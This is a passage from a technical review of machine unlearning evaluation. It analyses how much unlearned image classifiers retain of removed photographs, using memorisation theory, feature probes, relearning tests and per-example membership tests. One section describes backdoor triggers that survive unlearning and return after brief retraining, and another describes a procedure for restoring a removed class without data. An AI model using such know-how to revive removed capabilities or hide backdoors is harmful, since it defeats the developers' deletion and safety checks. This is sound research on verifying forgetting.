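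Of the purposes of unlearning, plain retraining serves safety worst. A developer who wants a model to lose dangerous knowledge of chemistry can't list every document that contributes to it, and much of the same knowledge has legitimate uses. Often the developer has no access to the original training data either. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, a membership-inference test on the forget set is also the wrong test here, because a model can pass it and still have the dangerous knowledge from other documents. Even the stricter reference $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus B)$ makes sense only when the model learns the behaviour from a definite set of examples. Triantafillou and colleagues give edge detection in images as an ability with no such set. Suppression is often more practical for safety but imperfect, and Bogen and colleagues add that no method can control how people use harmless-looking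 outputs.

Like Yoon and colleagues, Triantafillou and colleagues want different names for these purposes, but they chose the opposite labels. They call matching plain retraining "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing the whole pattern. Under either naming, the failure of retraining to make a model safe doesn't rule out using it to judge deletion requests, but it is a reason to say what the removal is for before treating closeness to a retrained model as success.

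The purpose also determines how to interpret SCRUB's extra accuracy on the two FairFace minority groups. If people withdrew their photographs for privacy, the extra accuracy is worrying to the extent that those photographs caused it. If the developer removed the photographs because their age labels were wrong, the extra accuracy would be welcome, because leftover influence from wrong labels would tend to make the model less accurate on correctly labelled faces.

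A third possible aim is to stop the model from estimating the ages of these groups at all. Plain retraining would then also fail, because its 31.25% accuracy is almost three times the 11% expected from random guessing among nine age bands. The appropriate reference would be a model trained without any photographs of the two groups, which would mean also removing the tenth that De Min and colleagues left in the training data.

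## Whether the extra accuracy comes from the removed people or from their group

A model that classifies more of the forget set correctly than a retrained model may retain information from the removed photographs, or it may just be better at classifying photographs of similar people. The scores that De Min and colleagues published can be used to roughly separate these two explanations, because group test accuracy covers only people who were in no model's training data.

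### Splitting the surplus

Write $F$ for forget accuracy and $G$ for group test accuracy, with $u$ for the unlearned model and $r$ for the retrained one. Adding and subtracting the two group test accuracies gives

$$F_u - F_r = (G_u - G_r) + \big[(F_u - G_u) - (F_r - G_r)\big].$$

The left side is the surplus in forget accuracy. The group-wide part, $G_u - G_r$, is how much better the unlearned model does on unseen members of the group. The term in square brackets is the example-specific part, which grows when a model does better on the removed photographs than on others of the same kind, as it would if it had memorised them.

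Subtracting $F_r - G_r$ accounts for any difference in difficulty between the removed photographs and the test photographs. On CelebA at an unlearning ratio of 0.9, plain retraining scored 20.2% on the forget set and 25.4% on unseen blond men, so the removed photographs were harder. The original model scored 44.0% and 41.1%, and that 2.9-point gap alone would understate its memory of the removed photographs. Its 23.8-point surplus over retraining on the forget set splits into 15.7 group-wide points and 8.1 example-specific points.

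The table shows the same calculation for African Americans aged 20 to 29 in FairFace, at a ratio of 0.9, with plain retraining as the reference. None of the approximate methods used reweighting here.

| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Group test accuracy (%) | Surplus in forget accuracy | Group-wide part | Example-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 38.5 | 37.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
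| Original model | 77.5 | 69.0 | 39.0 | 31.9 | 7.1 |
| MIU | 64.4 | 56.8 | 25.9 | 19.7 | 6.2 |
| L1-sparse | 57.1 | 51.0 | 18.6 | 13.9 | 4.7 |
| SCRUB | 52.7 | 48.7 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 2.6 |
| SalUn | 46.5 | 42.8 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Reweighted retraining | 53.6 | 53.9 | 15.1 | 16.8 | −1.7 |

For all four approximate methods, at least 70% of the extra accuracy that looks like memory of the removed people also appears for members of their group whom the model has never seen.

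The smaller terms are uncertain. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 4.4 points for SCRUB's forget accuracy and 4.9 for its group test accuracy. If the two varied independently, the standard error of the example-specific part would be about 4 points for SCRUB and 5 for SalUn, so neither SCRUB's 2.6 nor SalUn's 2.3 would be distinguishable from zero. For MIU and L1-sparse, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and their values are roughly twice that. The true errors are probably smaller, because forget accuracy and group test accuracy probably rise and fall together across runs, but checking this would require the scores for each run.

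Reweighted retraining gives another indication of the noise. It never used the removed photographs, so its example-specific part should be zero if that part measured only memory. The values were −1.7 on FairFace and +2.9 on CelebA at the same ratio.

### How the split depends on the forget set

The group-wide part is large in the table because the removal was large. At a ratio of 0.1, the original FairFace model's surplus over plain retraining was 7.5 points, of which 2.6 were group-wide. At 0.5, it was 21.2 points, of which 12.5 were group-wide. Across all three ratios, the example-specific part stayed between 4.9 and 8.7 points, while the group-wide part grew about twelvefold because each larger removal lowered the retrained model's accuracy on the whole group.

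At 0.5, most of the extra accuracy was specific to the removed examples for three of the four approximate methods. This part made up 5.0 of SCRUB's 7.6 extra points and 7.2 of SalUn's 8.8, and the remaining 2.6 and 1.6 points were group-wide. For L1-sparse, 10.7 of the 16.3 extra points were group-wide.

When researchers draw the forget set at random, the retained set has almost the same make-up as the full training set, so the group-wide part of the extra accuracy should nearly vanish. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a benchmark of 23 methods, includes such a test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from all classes. After unlearning with SCRUB, the model still classified every removed image correctly, 9.9 points above the retrained model, while its test accuracy was only 0.3 points higher. If the whole test set is treated as the group, 9.6 of the 9.9 points are specific to the removed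 images. *MUBox* used the settings from each method's original paper, so better tuning might have made SCRUB forget more.

The two parts can also cancel. On Waterbirds at 0.9, SalUn's forget accuracy was 40.0%, close to plain retraining's 41.3%. But SalUn did 10.9 points worse than retraining on unseen waterbirds on land, so its example-specific part was +9.6 points. SalUn seems to have damaged the model's ability to recognise the group while keeping some memory of the particular images, and the two effects happened to offset each other. The forget set had only about 50 images, so the exact figures are uncertain.

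### MIU's high forget accuracy

Among the approximate methods, MIU had the largest surplus on FairFace. De Min and colleagues attribute this to the calibration term protecting the group, not to poor unlearning. If they are right, the term should have raised forget accuracy and group test accuracy by about the same amount.

In the ablation at a ratio of 0.5, the calibration term raised forget accuracy by 11.6 points but group test accuracy by only 6.9. MIU without reweighting therefore had a gap of 8.6 points between the two scores, compared with 7.8 for the original model, which had forgotten nothing. At 0.9, MIU kept 6.2 of the original model's 7.1 example-specific points, but only 19.7 of its 31.9 group-wide points. So the calibration term protects the group, but it also seems to preserve or restore memory of the removed people.

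MIU does better with reweighting, which is part of the full method that De Min and colleagues propose. At a ratio of 0.5, it scored 71.6% on the forget set and 70.3% on unseen people, close to reweighted retraining's 69.3% and 69.6%. The example-specific part relative to reweighted retraining was 1.6 points, the smallest of the four methods. At 0.9 it was 3.9 points, compared with 1.4 for SCRUB with reweighting. The defence of MIU therefore holds fairly well for the full method at 0.5, but poorly for the version without reweighting, which De Min and colleagues were defending.

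De Min and colleagues also took the strong correlation between forget accuracy and group test accuracy to mean that the models treat the forget set like unseen data. But a correlation only requires the two scores to move together. If forget accuracy were always exactly eight points above group test accuracy, the correlation would be perfect even if the models still retained information about the forget set. The correlation is 0.998 across the original model, plain retraining and the four approximate methods in the table above, and the original model fits the pattern as well as the others do, even though it was trained on the forget set.

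### Why networks memorise rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorisation by leaving one example out. For a training procedure $A$, a dataset $S$ and an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $h$ is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without the example. If networks trained on a photograph classify it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained on everything else do so 30% of the time, the score is 0.65.

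Averaged over examples and possible datasets, this score equals the expected difference between accuracy on training data and accuracy on unseen data, which is why $F - G$ can be read as memory. For the original FairFace model at 0.9, the difference was 8.5 points, so training on a photograph raised the chance of classifying it correctly by about 8.5 points on average. Removing nine tenths of the group at once lowered accuracy on everyone else in the group by 31.9 points. That loss comes from removing many people together, and one person's request would hardly produce it.

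Feldman then explains why a good learner has to memorise. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, differ in species, angle and surroundings. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail of others are rare. A learner often cannot predict the label for a subpopulation without training on at least one example from it.

Suppose a dataset of $n$ examples contains exactly one example from some subpopulation. If the subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all data, learning that label will help with future cases. If it is far rarer, the example is an outlier and learning it is nearly useless. A single example gives the learner no way to tell which is true, so the best strategy is to fit both kinds. In the simplest version of Feldman's model, the expected error satisfies

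$$\mathrm{err}(A) \ge \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of one-off examples that the trained model gets wrong}],$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]},$$

where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest achievable error and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The quantity $\tau_1$ is the frequency one should expect a subpopulation to have, given that exactly one of its examples turned up. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 points above the optimum.

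A network needs to memorise common examples much less, because it can learn their labels from similar ones. The original models fit this prediction. At a ratio of 0.9, the example-specific part was 20.5 points for waterbirds on land, a group with 56 training images, and 7.1 for African Americans aged 20 to 29, one of FairFace's larger groups. It was only 8.1 for blond men, although they make up just 0.8% of CelebA. The prediction depends on the number of similar examples rather than their share of the data, and CelebA is a much larger dataset, so the network still trains on many blond men.

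Three groups, each from a different dataset, provide weak confirmation. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how well theoretical results of this kind apply to more typical datasets.

### Group-wide skill can still come from the removed people

Feldman's theory gives a reason to doubt that the example-specific part measures what a model kept from the removed people and the group-wide part measures everything else. The theory assumes "coupling", meaning that a model's prediction on one training example tends to agree with its predictions on the rest of the same subpopulation. Feldman shows that this holds for some linear classifiers and expects it to hold for deep networks.

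With coupling, fitting a photograph of one 80-year-old helps the network with other people who look similar. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. The influence of a removed person can therefore appear in the group-wide part of the extra accuracy. The split shows where the extra accuracy occurs, but not which photographs caused it.

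On FairFace, the original model's test accuracy on the group was 31.9 points higher than plain retraining gave. Reweighted retraining recovered 16.8 of those points. The other 15.1 seem to depend on having more, and more varied, photographs of the group.

SCRUB's group-wide part, 11.6 points, is smaller than 16.8, so it could come entirely from a stronger tendency to place African American faces in the 20–29 band. SCRUB did not reweight the data in this test, so it may have kept that tendency from the original model. Strictly, this would be residual influence, because the original model acquired the tendency partly from the forget set. But it would reflect how many people of that age and ethnicity were in the data, and would reveal almost nothing about any one of them.

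SCRUB's 25-point lead on the two FairFace minority groups is measured only on people outside the training data, so it is group-wide. Any extra accuracy specific to the removed examples is unknown without the forget accuracy. The long-tail argument suggests that this extra accuracy would be larger for such small groups. Because of coupling, even the 25 points could come partly from the removed photographs.

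### Rare and difficult examples after unlearning

If networks memorise rare records more, unlearning methods have more to remove for those records. Wei and colleagues tested this with emails from the energy company Enron, many of which contain phone numbers. Houston's area code, 713, occurs 135,307 times in the collection, and Allentown's, 484, occurs once. The researchers picked a random forget set of emails, then made a second version in which they changed only the area codes, replacing them with the rarest one. They trained one language model on each version together with the same retained emails. Both models have the same retrained reference, so any difference in leakage must come from the area code.

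They measured leakage relative to retraining as

$$\mathrm{PL} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_u - \mathrm{AUC}_r}{\mathrm{AUC}_r},$$

where AUC is the probability that a membership-inference test ranks a random forget example as more likely to be training data than a random test example. Zero means that the unlearned model leaks as much as a retrained one, a positive value suggests too little forgetting, and a negative value suggests too much.

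The table shows GPT-2's leakage, measured with a test based on the language model's loss. The last column comes from a third experiment, in which the forget set consisted of emails that actually contained the rarest area codes.

| Model | Random emails | Same emails, rarest area code | Emails with naturally rare area codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| After SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |

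After SCRUB, the leakage was 50% higher for the altered emails than for the originals, and 92% higher for the naturally rare ones. Most of this gap existed before unlearning. SCRUB then removed about 12% of the leakage for random emails but only about 6% for the naturally rare ones. Wei and colleagues limited every method to computation equal to at most ten passes over a forget set that made up 1% of the data, so SCRUB might do better with more training.

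The headline figure of at least 20% more leakage holds in most of the comparisons across six unlearning methods, but not all. With Llama 2 7B, a larger model, the method that only raises the loss on the forget set scored −0.562 for the random emails and −0.430 for the altered ones. Both scores mean that it forgot too much, but the altered emails, which were the rare records, were closer to the target. The study also uses "minority" for any under-represented value, such as an area code, which is not a demographic group. It is good evidence that rare records leave stronger traces of themselves.

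Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by the memorisation score and built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores. With most unlearning methods, the more memorised the images were, the further the resulting model was from a retrained one. For the least memorised images, the original model was already close to a retrained one, so almost no unlearning was needed.

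SalUn showed the opposite pattern. Its random labels push accuracy far below a retrained network's on images that any network would get right, but bring it closer to the retrained network's on images that a retrained network often gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore split a mixed forget set into thirds by memorisation score. They left the least memorised third alone, fine-tuned on the retained data for the middle third and used SalUn for the most memorised third. This combination scored 0.965 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with retraining in forget, retained and test accuracy. The best of four single methods applied to the whole set scored 0.849.

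A similar test in *MUBox* removed the 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images on which the original model had the highest loss. Li and colleagues called this the "best case" because they expected such images to be easy to forget. A network retrained without these images classified 67.3% of them correctly, compared with 99.2% for the network produced by SCRUB.

Membership inference based on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the classes, nevertheless labelled 89.0% of the images as unseen after SCRUB, compared with 60.4% after retraining. This is weak evidence that SCRUB had forgotten the images, because the same test labelled 100% of them as unseen in the original model, which had trained on them. The original model classified these images correctly but spread its probability widely, which is apparently why the test labelled them as unseen. A test based on confidence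 in the correct class labelled only 22.0% as unseen after SCRUB, compared with 54.6% after retraining.

By the long-tail argument, SCRUB's 31.9 points probably come from memory of the removed images, since images with a high loss tend to be unusual. The published scores can't confirm this, because *MUBox* has no set of equally difficult test images. SCRUB's overall test accuracy was only 0.4 points above retraining's, but that doesn't rule out a large improvement on such images. If they made up 2% of the test set, the same share as the removed images in the training data, a 20-point improvement on them would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 points.

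### Forget sets with a long tail

A class can be rare in the forget set without being rare in the training data. A person who closes a shopping account leaves behind many records in a few favourite categories and very few in the others. *FaLW* imitates this with CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes are the same size. The number of images removed from the $k$-th class is proportional to $k^{-\gamma}$, so with $\gamma = 1$ the tenth class loses a tenth as many images as the first. The tenth class is rare in the forget set but keeps most of its training images, so it isn't a minority group. The first class loses the most images, which puts it closer to the position of blond men in CelebA.

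For each removed image, the paper's own method compares the model's probability for the correct class with its probabilities for unseen images of that class. This amounts to measuring $F - G$ one image at a time, and it needs no retrained model. Its weakness is that the removed images may be harder or easier than the unseen ones, as they were on CelebA.

*FaLW* reports that the deviation from retraining is largest for classes that are rare in the forget set, but it contradicts itself on whether those classes are forgotten too little or too much. One passage describes too little forgetting, which worsens as the imbalance grows, but the summary that follows describes too much. The results support checking each class separately, but they don't show which classes a method is likely to remember.

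### When unlearning removes a shortcut

Kwon and colleagues found that unlearning can also raise accuracy by removing a misleading cue. In their version of Waterbirds, the background matched the type of bird in 99.5% of the training images. They tried to make a network forget one type of bird by raising the network's loss on images of that type.

During unlearning, the loss on images with a mismatched background first rose and then fell sharply, so the network was getting better at some of the images it was supposed to forget. To find out why, Kwon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the background from the network's internal features. The classifier's accuracy dropped after unlearning, which suggests that the network had lost much of its information about backgrounds but kept some information about the birds.

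The target accuracy for a removed class is 0%, but after unlearning the network still classified 23.5% of unseen images of the bird correctly. It was right on 45.2% of the images with one kind of background and 1.8% of those with the other, an unevenness that can't be seen in the average.

Something similar may have contributed to SCRUB's FairFace results. The plainly retrained network seemed to treat ethnicity as evidence against the 20–29 band, and an unlearning method that weakened this rule would raise accuracy on the group without retaining information about the removed people. SCRUB's equalized odds score of 15.6, against 23.1 for plain retraining, is consistent with this. But the original model scored 5.5, so SCRUB may simply have kept some of its more even treatment. Kwon and colleagues' test could help decide between these explanations. If a simple classifier identified ethnicity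 much less accurately from SCRUB's features than from the original model's, that would favour the first explanation. The analogy is also loose, because Kwon and colleagues removed a whole class, while De Min and colleagues removed part of a group.

### What each view would count as failure

If plain retraining is the standard, both parts of a surplus are failures, and so is a deficit. In the FairFace test at 0.9, MIU without reweighting misses that standard by the most and SalUn by the least. On Waterbirds, SalUn fails on both parts, even though its forget accuracy almost exactly matches that of retraining.

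People who want to protect groups would accept extra accuracy across the whole group, up to the level of reweighted retraining, but they have no reason to accept extra accuracy specific to the removed people. Measured against reweighted retraining, SCRUB's forget accuracy on FairFace at 0.9 is only 0.9 points too low. This small gap combines two larger errors, a group test accuracy 5.2 points too low and an example-specific part of +4.3 points, although the noise in SCRUB's scores makes the second figure doubtful. MIU without reweighting protects the group, with test accuracy 2.9 points above the reference, but its example-specific part is 7.9 points, the largest of the four methods. Using reweighted retraining as the reference therefore justifies most of MIU's extra group accuracy, but none of its apparent memory of the removed people.

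For those who think that matching a retrained model is not enough, which measure matters depends on why the developer removed the data. A person who withdrew a photograph for privacy has most reason to worry about the example-specific part, though because of coupling, a small value doesn't prove that the photograph has no influence. If the aim is to stop the model from estimating a group's ages at all, group test accuracy itself matters, because both parts only measure distance from a retrained model. Neither part matters to those who judge unlearning by the procedure alone.

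## Whether good forgetting scores show that the data are gone

A model could match a retrained one on every accuracy measure and still hold traces of the removed photographs. Forget accuracy, group test accuracy and the usual membership tests are all calculated from a model's outputs, usually averaged over many examples. Researchers have found influence from the removed data in models with good scores by examining the network's internal features, training it a little further, or testing the removed examples one at a time.

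### Features that stay when the outputs change

An image classifier works in two stages. Most of its layers turn an image into a list of features $z$, and the final layer gives each class $c$ a score,

$$s_c = w_c^\top z + b_c .$$

The model predicts the class with the highest score. A developer can stop it from predicting one class by deleting that class's score, or by lowering the bias $b_c$ until another class always scores higher. Accuracy on the class then drops to zero, although the features have not changed.

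Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove a more general result. For any model, even a retrained one, there is a second model that gives the same outputs on every input but has a hidden layer that also contains all the features the original model had before unlearning, connected to the output by weights of zero. Any score that depends only on outputs is the same for both models, so no such score can prove that the original features are gone. Nobody would build this second model by accident, but an unlearning method can produce a milder version of it.

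To see how often this happens, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 14 methods to make small networks forget the digit 3 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They ran the same comparison on pictures of clothing. Almost every method brought forget accuracy down to 0.6% or less, so this score did not distinguish between them.

They then trained probes, which are small linear models that predict a piece of information from one layer of a network. For example, a probe can measure how well the layer separates the forgotten digit from the others. Even a network trained without any 3s computes features that partly pick them out, because 3s resemble digits it was trained on. The researchers therefore used five retrained networks as the reference, running the same probes on them and measuring how far each method's results were from their average.

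Deleting the digit's output left every probe at its original value. After gradient-based unlearning, a new final layer could relearn the digit better than it could on the retrained networks. Methods that cut selected directions out of the features erased more than retraining would. None of the approximate methods matched the retrained networks on every probe. *Erased, but Not Gone* also reports this kind of mismatch.

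The problem isn't limited to small networks. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, removed 100 random classes from ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million photographs, using a ResNet-50. They compared features with a measure called centred kernel alignment. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' features for the same images, one row per image, with the average subtracted from each column. In its simplest form the measure is

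$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of features differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

Every unlearned model had features closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's, including models whose accuracies nearly matched the retrained model's. The ranking of the methods also changed when Kim and colleagues compared features instead of accuracy. These results show that the methods did not reproduce retraining, but they are weaker evidence that the models retained information about the removed images, because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights and most of what the two share comes from the 900 classes that stayed.

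Removing randomly chosen classes is also an easy test, because the model can learn similar features from the remaining classes. Kim and colleagues therefore propose removing classes that resemble those in a later task, so that successful unlearning would have to change the model's features more.

Backdoors give cleaner evidence. An attacker stamps a trigger, such as a small patch, on some training images and gives them a false label, so the model later assigns that label to any image with the trigger. The model learns little or nothing about most triggers from ordinary images. Bhattacharjee and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 this way with three kinds of trigger and assumed that the developer had found a tenth of the poisoned images. After retraining without that tenth, the attack still worked 76% to 100% of the time, because the model still learned the trigger from the other nine tenths.

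Editing a single layer, either the last or a middle one, cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. For edits to the last layer, the table shows the attack's success rate when the researchers instead read the predictions from the features just before the edited layer, alongside the rate for a clean network.

| Trigger | Features before the edit | Features of a clean network |
|---|---|---|
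| Patch | 94% | 1.5% |
| Blended noise | 100% | 58% |
| Warped image | 73% | 2.4% |

The trigger was still in the network in all three cases. The clean network matters as a comparison because, as the 58% shows, a probe can learn part of the blended trigger from features that never encoded an attack.

On FairFace, a feature test would need a different form because De Min and colleagues removed most of a group's photographs rather than a whole class. They could freeze each model's features, train a new final layer on the same group-balanced photographs, and measure group test accuracy again. If the retrained models then matched SCRUB, its 25-point lead on the two minority groups would come mostly from how readily its final layer predicts those ages for those ethnicities. If SCRUB still scored higher, its features would separate older faces better. That advantage could come from the removed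 photographs or from SCRUB's extra training on the retained ones, so the test could narrow down the explanation but not confirm incomplete forgetting.

### Accuracy that comes back

The network with the edited last layer recovered its backdoor after one training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images. The three attacks then worked 97%, 100% and 76% of the time, while their success rates on a clean network given the same step stayed at 1% to 2%. This is a relearning test, in which the tester trains the model briefly and checks whether forgotten performance returns faster than in a network that never had it.

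The lost accuracy can even return without any of the removed examples. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used unlearning methods to remove 500 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 airplane images from a ResNet-18. They chose atypical airplanes, which networks tend to misclassify unless trained on them. A network retrained without these images classified just under half of them correctly. SCRUB and several other methods lowered accuracy on the images to about the same level, so they had succeeded as measured by forget accuracy.

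The researchers then fine-tuned each network for a few epochs on the retained set alone. Forget accuracy rose to nearly 100% for SCRUB and for random relabelling, the idea behind SalUn, but hardly changed for the retrained network. Since the fine-tuning data contained none of the 500 images and did not help the retrained network classify them, the unlearned networks must have kept the information in their weights. The effect also appeared with a larger network, on CIFAR-100 and on higher-resolution photographs.

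Siddiqui and colleagues trace the difference to how far each method moves the weights. They measured accuracy along the straight line between the original weights $\theta_o$ and the new weights $\theta_u$,

$$\theta(a) = (1 - a)\,\theta_o + a\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1 .$$

Accuracy collapsed partway along the line between the weights of the original and retrained networks, so the two had settled on quite different solutions. There was no such collapse between the original and SCRUB's network, which lay close enough to the original that a little training could return it there. L1-sparse moved the weights further and resisted relearning better. Adding random noise to every weight before fine-tuning resisted it better still, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy.

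This test works only when the retrained network's accuracy leaves room for improvement. For typical or randomly chosen airplanes, its accuracy was already almost perfect, so a rise would not be informative.

Relearning can also succeed on a network that never trained on the removed data. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, restore a removed class without using any real images:

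1. They draw random feature vectors and feed them to the final layer.
2. They keep the vectors that the layer assigns to a retained class with the most confidence, along with those labels.
3. They take the vectors that it classifies with the least confidence and relabel them as the removed class.
4. They train only the final layer on both sets, then test it on unseen images of the removed class.

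Low confidence is common near the boundaries between classes, so step 3 tests whether a new boundary for the removed class can form there. The table gives the average percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on the removed class after this procedure. Before the procedure, the retrained networks scored zero and the unlearned ones scored at most about 1%, except for SalUn, which scored 8.4% on CIFAR-10. DELETE is another approximate method.

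| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 75.0 | 35.8 |
| SalUn | 80.9 | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| DELETE | 95.2 | 61.4 | 33.8 |

On CIFAR-10, retrained networks recovered just as much as SCRUB's 33.2%, so that score alone doesn't show that SCRUB failed to forget. On CIFAR-100, SCRUB recovered 28 points more than retraining, which suggests leftover structure. SalUn did badly on CIFAR-10 and well on CIFAR-100, so a method's result on one dataset is a poor predictor of its result on another.

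Dehghani and colleagues build the comparison into their score. Let $R_f$ be the rise in accuracy on the removed class, as a fraction, and $R_r$ be one minus any loss of accuracy on the other classes. The relearning score is

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{2 R_r R_f}{R_r + R_f}, \qquad \Delta\mathrm{RS} = \mathrm{RS}_{\text{unlearned}} - \mathrm{RS}_{\text{retrained}} .$$

A rise of 33 points with a drop of 3 points elsewhere gives a score of about 0.49. The researchers treat only a positive $\Delta\mathrm{RS}$ as evidence of structure left by the removed class. Even then, they don't claim that the network remembers particular training images, since the test measures recognition of new images.

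An average over classes can hide leftover structure. On TinyImageNet, SCRUB's average was slightly below retraining's, but its $\Delta\mathrm{RS}$ reached 0.28 for one class. The results also depend on the test. The same researchers applied an earlier test to TinyImageNet that rebuilds the final layer from five real images of the removed class. This raised SCRUB's average accuracy on the removed class to 59.2%, compared with 4.2% for retraining.

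A relearning test would suit the FairFace minority groups. With plain retraining, the model classified only 31.25% of unseen people in these groups correctly, so accuracy on the removed photographs probably has plenty of room to rise. De Min and colleagues could fine-tune SCRUB's model and several retrained models on the retained set, then track accuracy for these groups on both the removed photographs and unseen people. If accuracy jumped only on the removed photographs, and only in SCRUB's model, that would strongly confirm incomplete forgetting. A similar rise on both would show only that accuracy had improved for the group as a whole. The forget set probably holds several times as many photographs of these groups as the test set does, so the result would be less noisy than the 56.25%.

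SCRUB's training may already include something like this test, because its last epochs use only the retained set, which is much the same training that brought back the airplanes. Comparing the model's accuracy on the removed photographs before and after those epochs would show whether it returned.

### Averages that hide uneven forgetting

Suppose a forget set contains two photographs, and retrained models classify each one correctly half the time. An unlearned model that always classifies the first correctly and the second incorrectly has the same average accuracy, 50%. But it has forgotten too little about the first photograph and too much about the second, and both errors could reveal that the photographs were in the training data.

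In *BalDRO*, Shao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in language models. They used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the removed answers less probable than they were under the original model. The model soon forgot some examples more than others, even though they had started out alike. In one pair of questions, it forgot the first answer but still gave the second. All the examples are trained together and stop at the same point, so training long enough to remove the hardest answers lowers the probability of the easier ones too far.

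Their remedy gives more weight to the examples that the model still remembers. Write $\ell_i$ for a loss that is high when the model remembers example $i$. Instead of the average loss over $n$ examples, one version of BalDRO minimises

$$\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\ell_i/\beta}\right).$$

When $\beta$ is very large, this is close to the ordinary average. When $\beta$ is close to zero, only the best-remembered example counts.

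The table shows the results after removing 1% of TOFU, with that version of BalDRO added to NPO and to SimNPO, a simpler variant. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model's preferences between right and wrong answers match a retrained model's, where 1 is best. The last column is the AUC of a membership test based on the model's loss, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Model | Forget quality | Membership AUC |
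|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Retrained | 1.000 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.766 | 0.468 |
| NPO with BalDRO | 0.990 | 0.348 |
| SimNPO | 0.405 | 0.493 |
| SimNPO with BalDRO | 0.579 | 0.177 |

The retrained model has an AUC of about 0.5, and 0.177 is far below that, although Shao and colleagues describe the falling AUC as stronger suppression of the signs of membership. An attacker who reversed the test's ranking would have an AUC of 0.823 and could pick out most of the removed examples. For NPO, BalDRO brought forget quality almost to its ideal value but moved the membership score away from its ideal value. The forget set covers only two of the 200 authors, so small differences in the table mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain 0.177.

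Uneven forgetting could easily have occurred in the FairFace comparison. If the two large groups, people in their twenties and thirties, supplied most of the forget set, they also determined most of SCRUB's updates on it. SCRUB could then have lowered accuracy too much on photographs of these groups and too little on those of older people, while its overall forget accuracy stayed close to that of retraining.

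Forget accuracy for the minority groups alone would reveal this, but it is missing. Even a large surplus in that figure would not be conclusive evidence against SCRUB, because some of it could come from general skill on older faces. Measuring accuracy for single photographs would require far more than three runs per method, since in three runs each photograph can be classified correctly only zero to three times.

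### Membership tests fitted to each example

Matching a retrained model's score on a weak membership test is no evidence that a method has made a model forget. In De Min and colleagues' results for African Americans aged 20 to 29 at an unlearning ratio of 0.9, the membership test labelled only 2.7% of the removed photographs as unseen after plain retraining, although the retrained model had never seen any of them. SCRUB's result was within 0.3 points of that, but its forget accuracy was 14 points higher than the retrained model's.

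Tests like this apply one rule to every example. Suppose they classify an example as training data if its loss is below 0.5. A difficult photograph with a loss of 1 after unlearning would be classified as unseen. But if models that never trained on this photograph usually have a loss of about 3 on it, a loss of 1 clearly shows that some effect of training on it remains.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, dealt with this by fitting a separate test to each example. Their test, U-LiRA, works as follows:

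1. The tester trains many models on random parts of the data, so that some include the example and others do not.
2. The tester applies the unlearning method to the models that include it.
3. For every model, the tester records the probability $p$ of the correct class, rescaled as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. The tester fits one normal distribution to the values from models that unlearned the example and another to those from models that never trained on it.
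5. Given a new model with the value $o$, the tester calculates the probability that it once trained on the example.

If the two distributions have means $\mu_u$ and $\mu_r$ and variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_r^2$, that probability is

$$P(\text{trained, then unlearned}) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2) + \mathcal{N}(o;\mu_r,\sigma_r^2)} .$$

Perfect unlearning makes the two distributions the same, so the answer is always one half.

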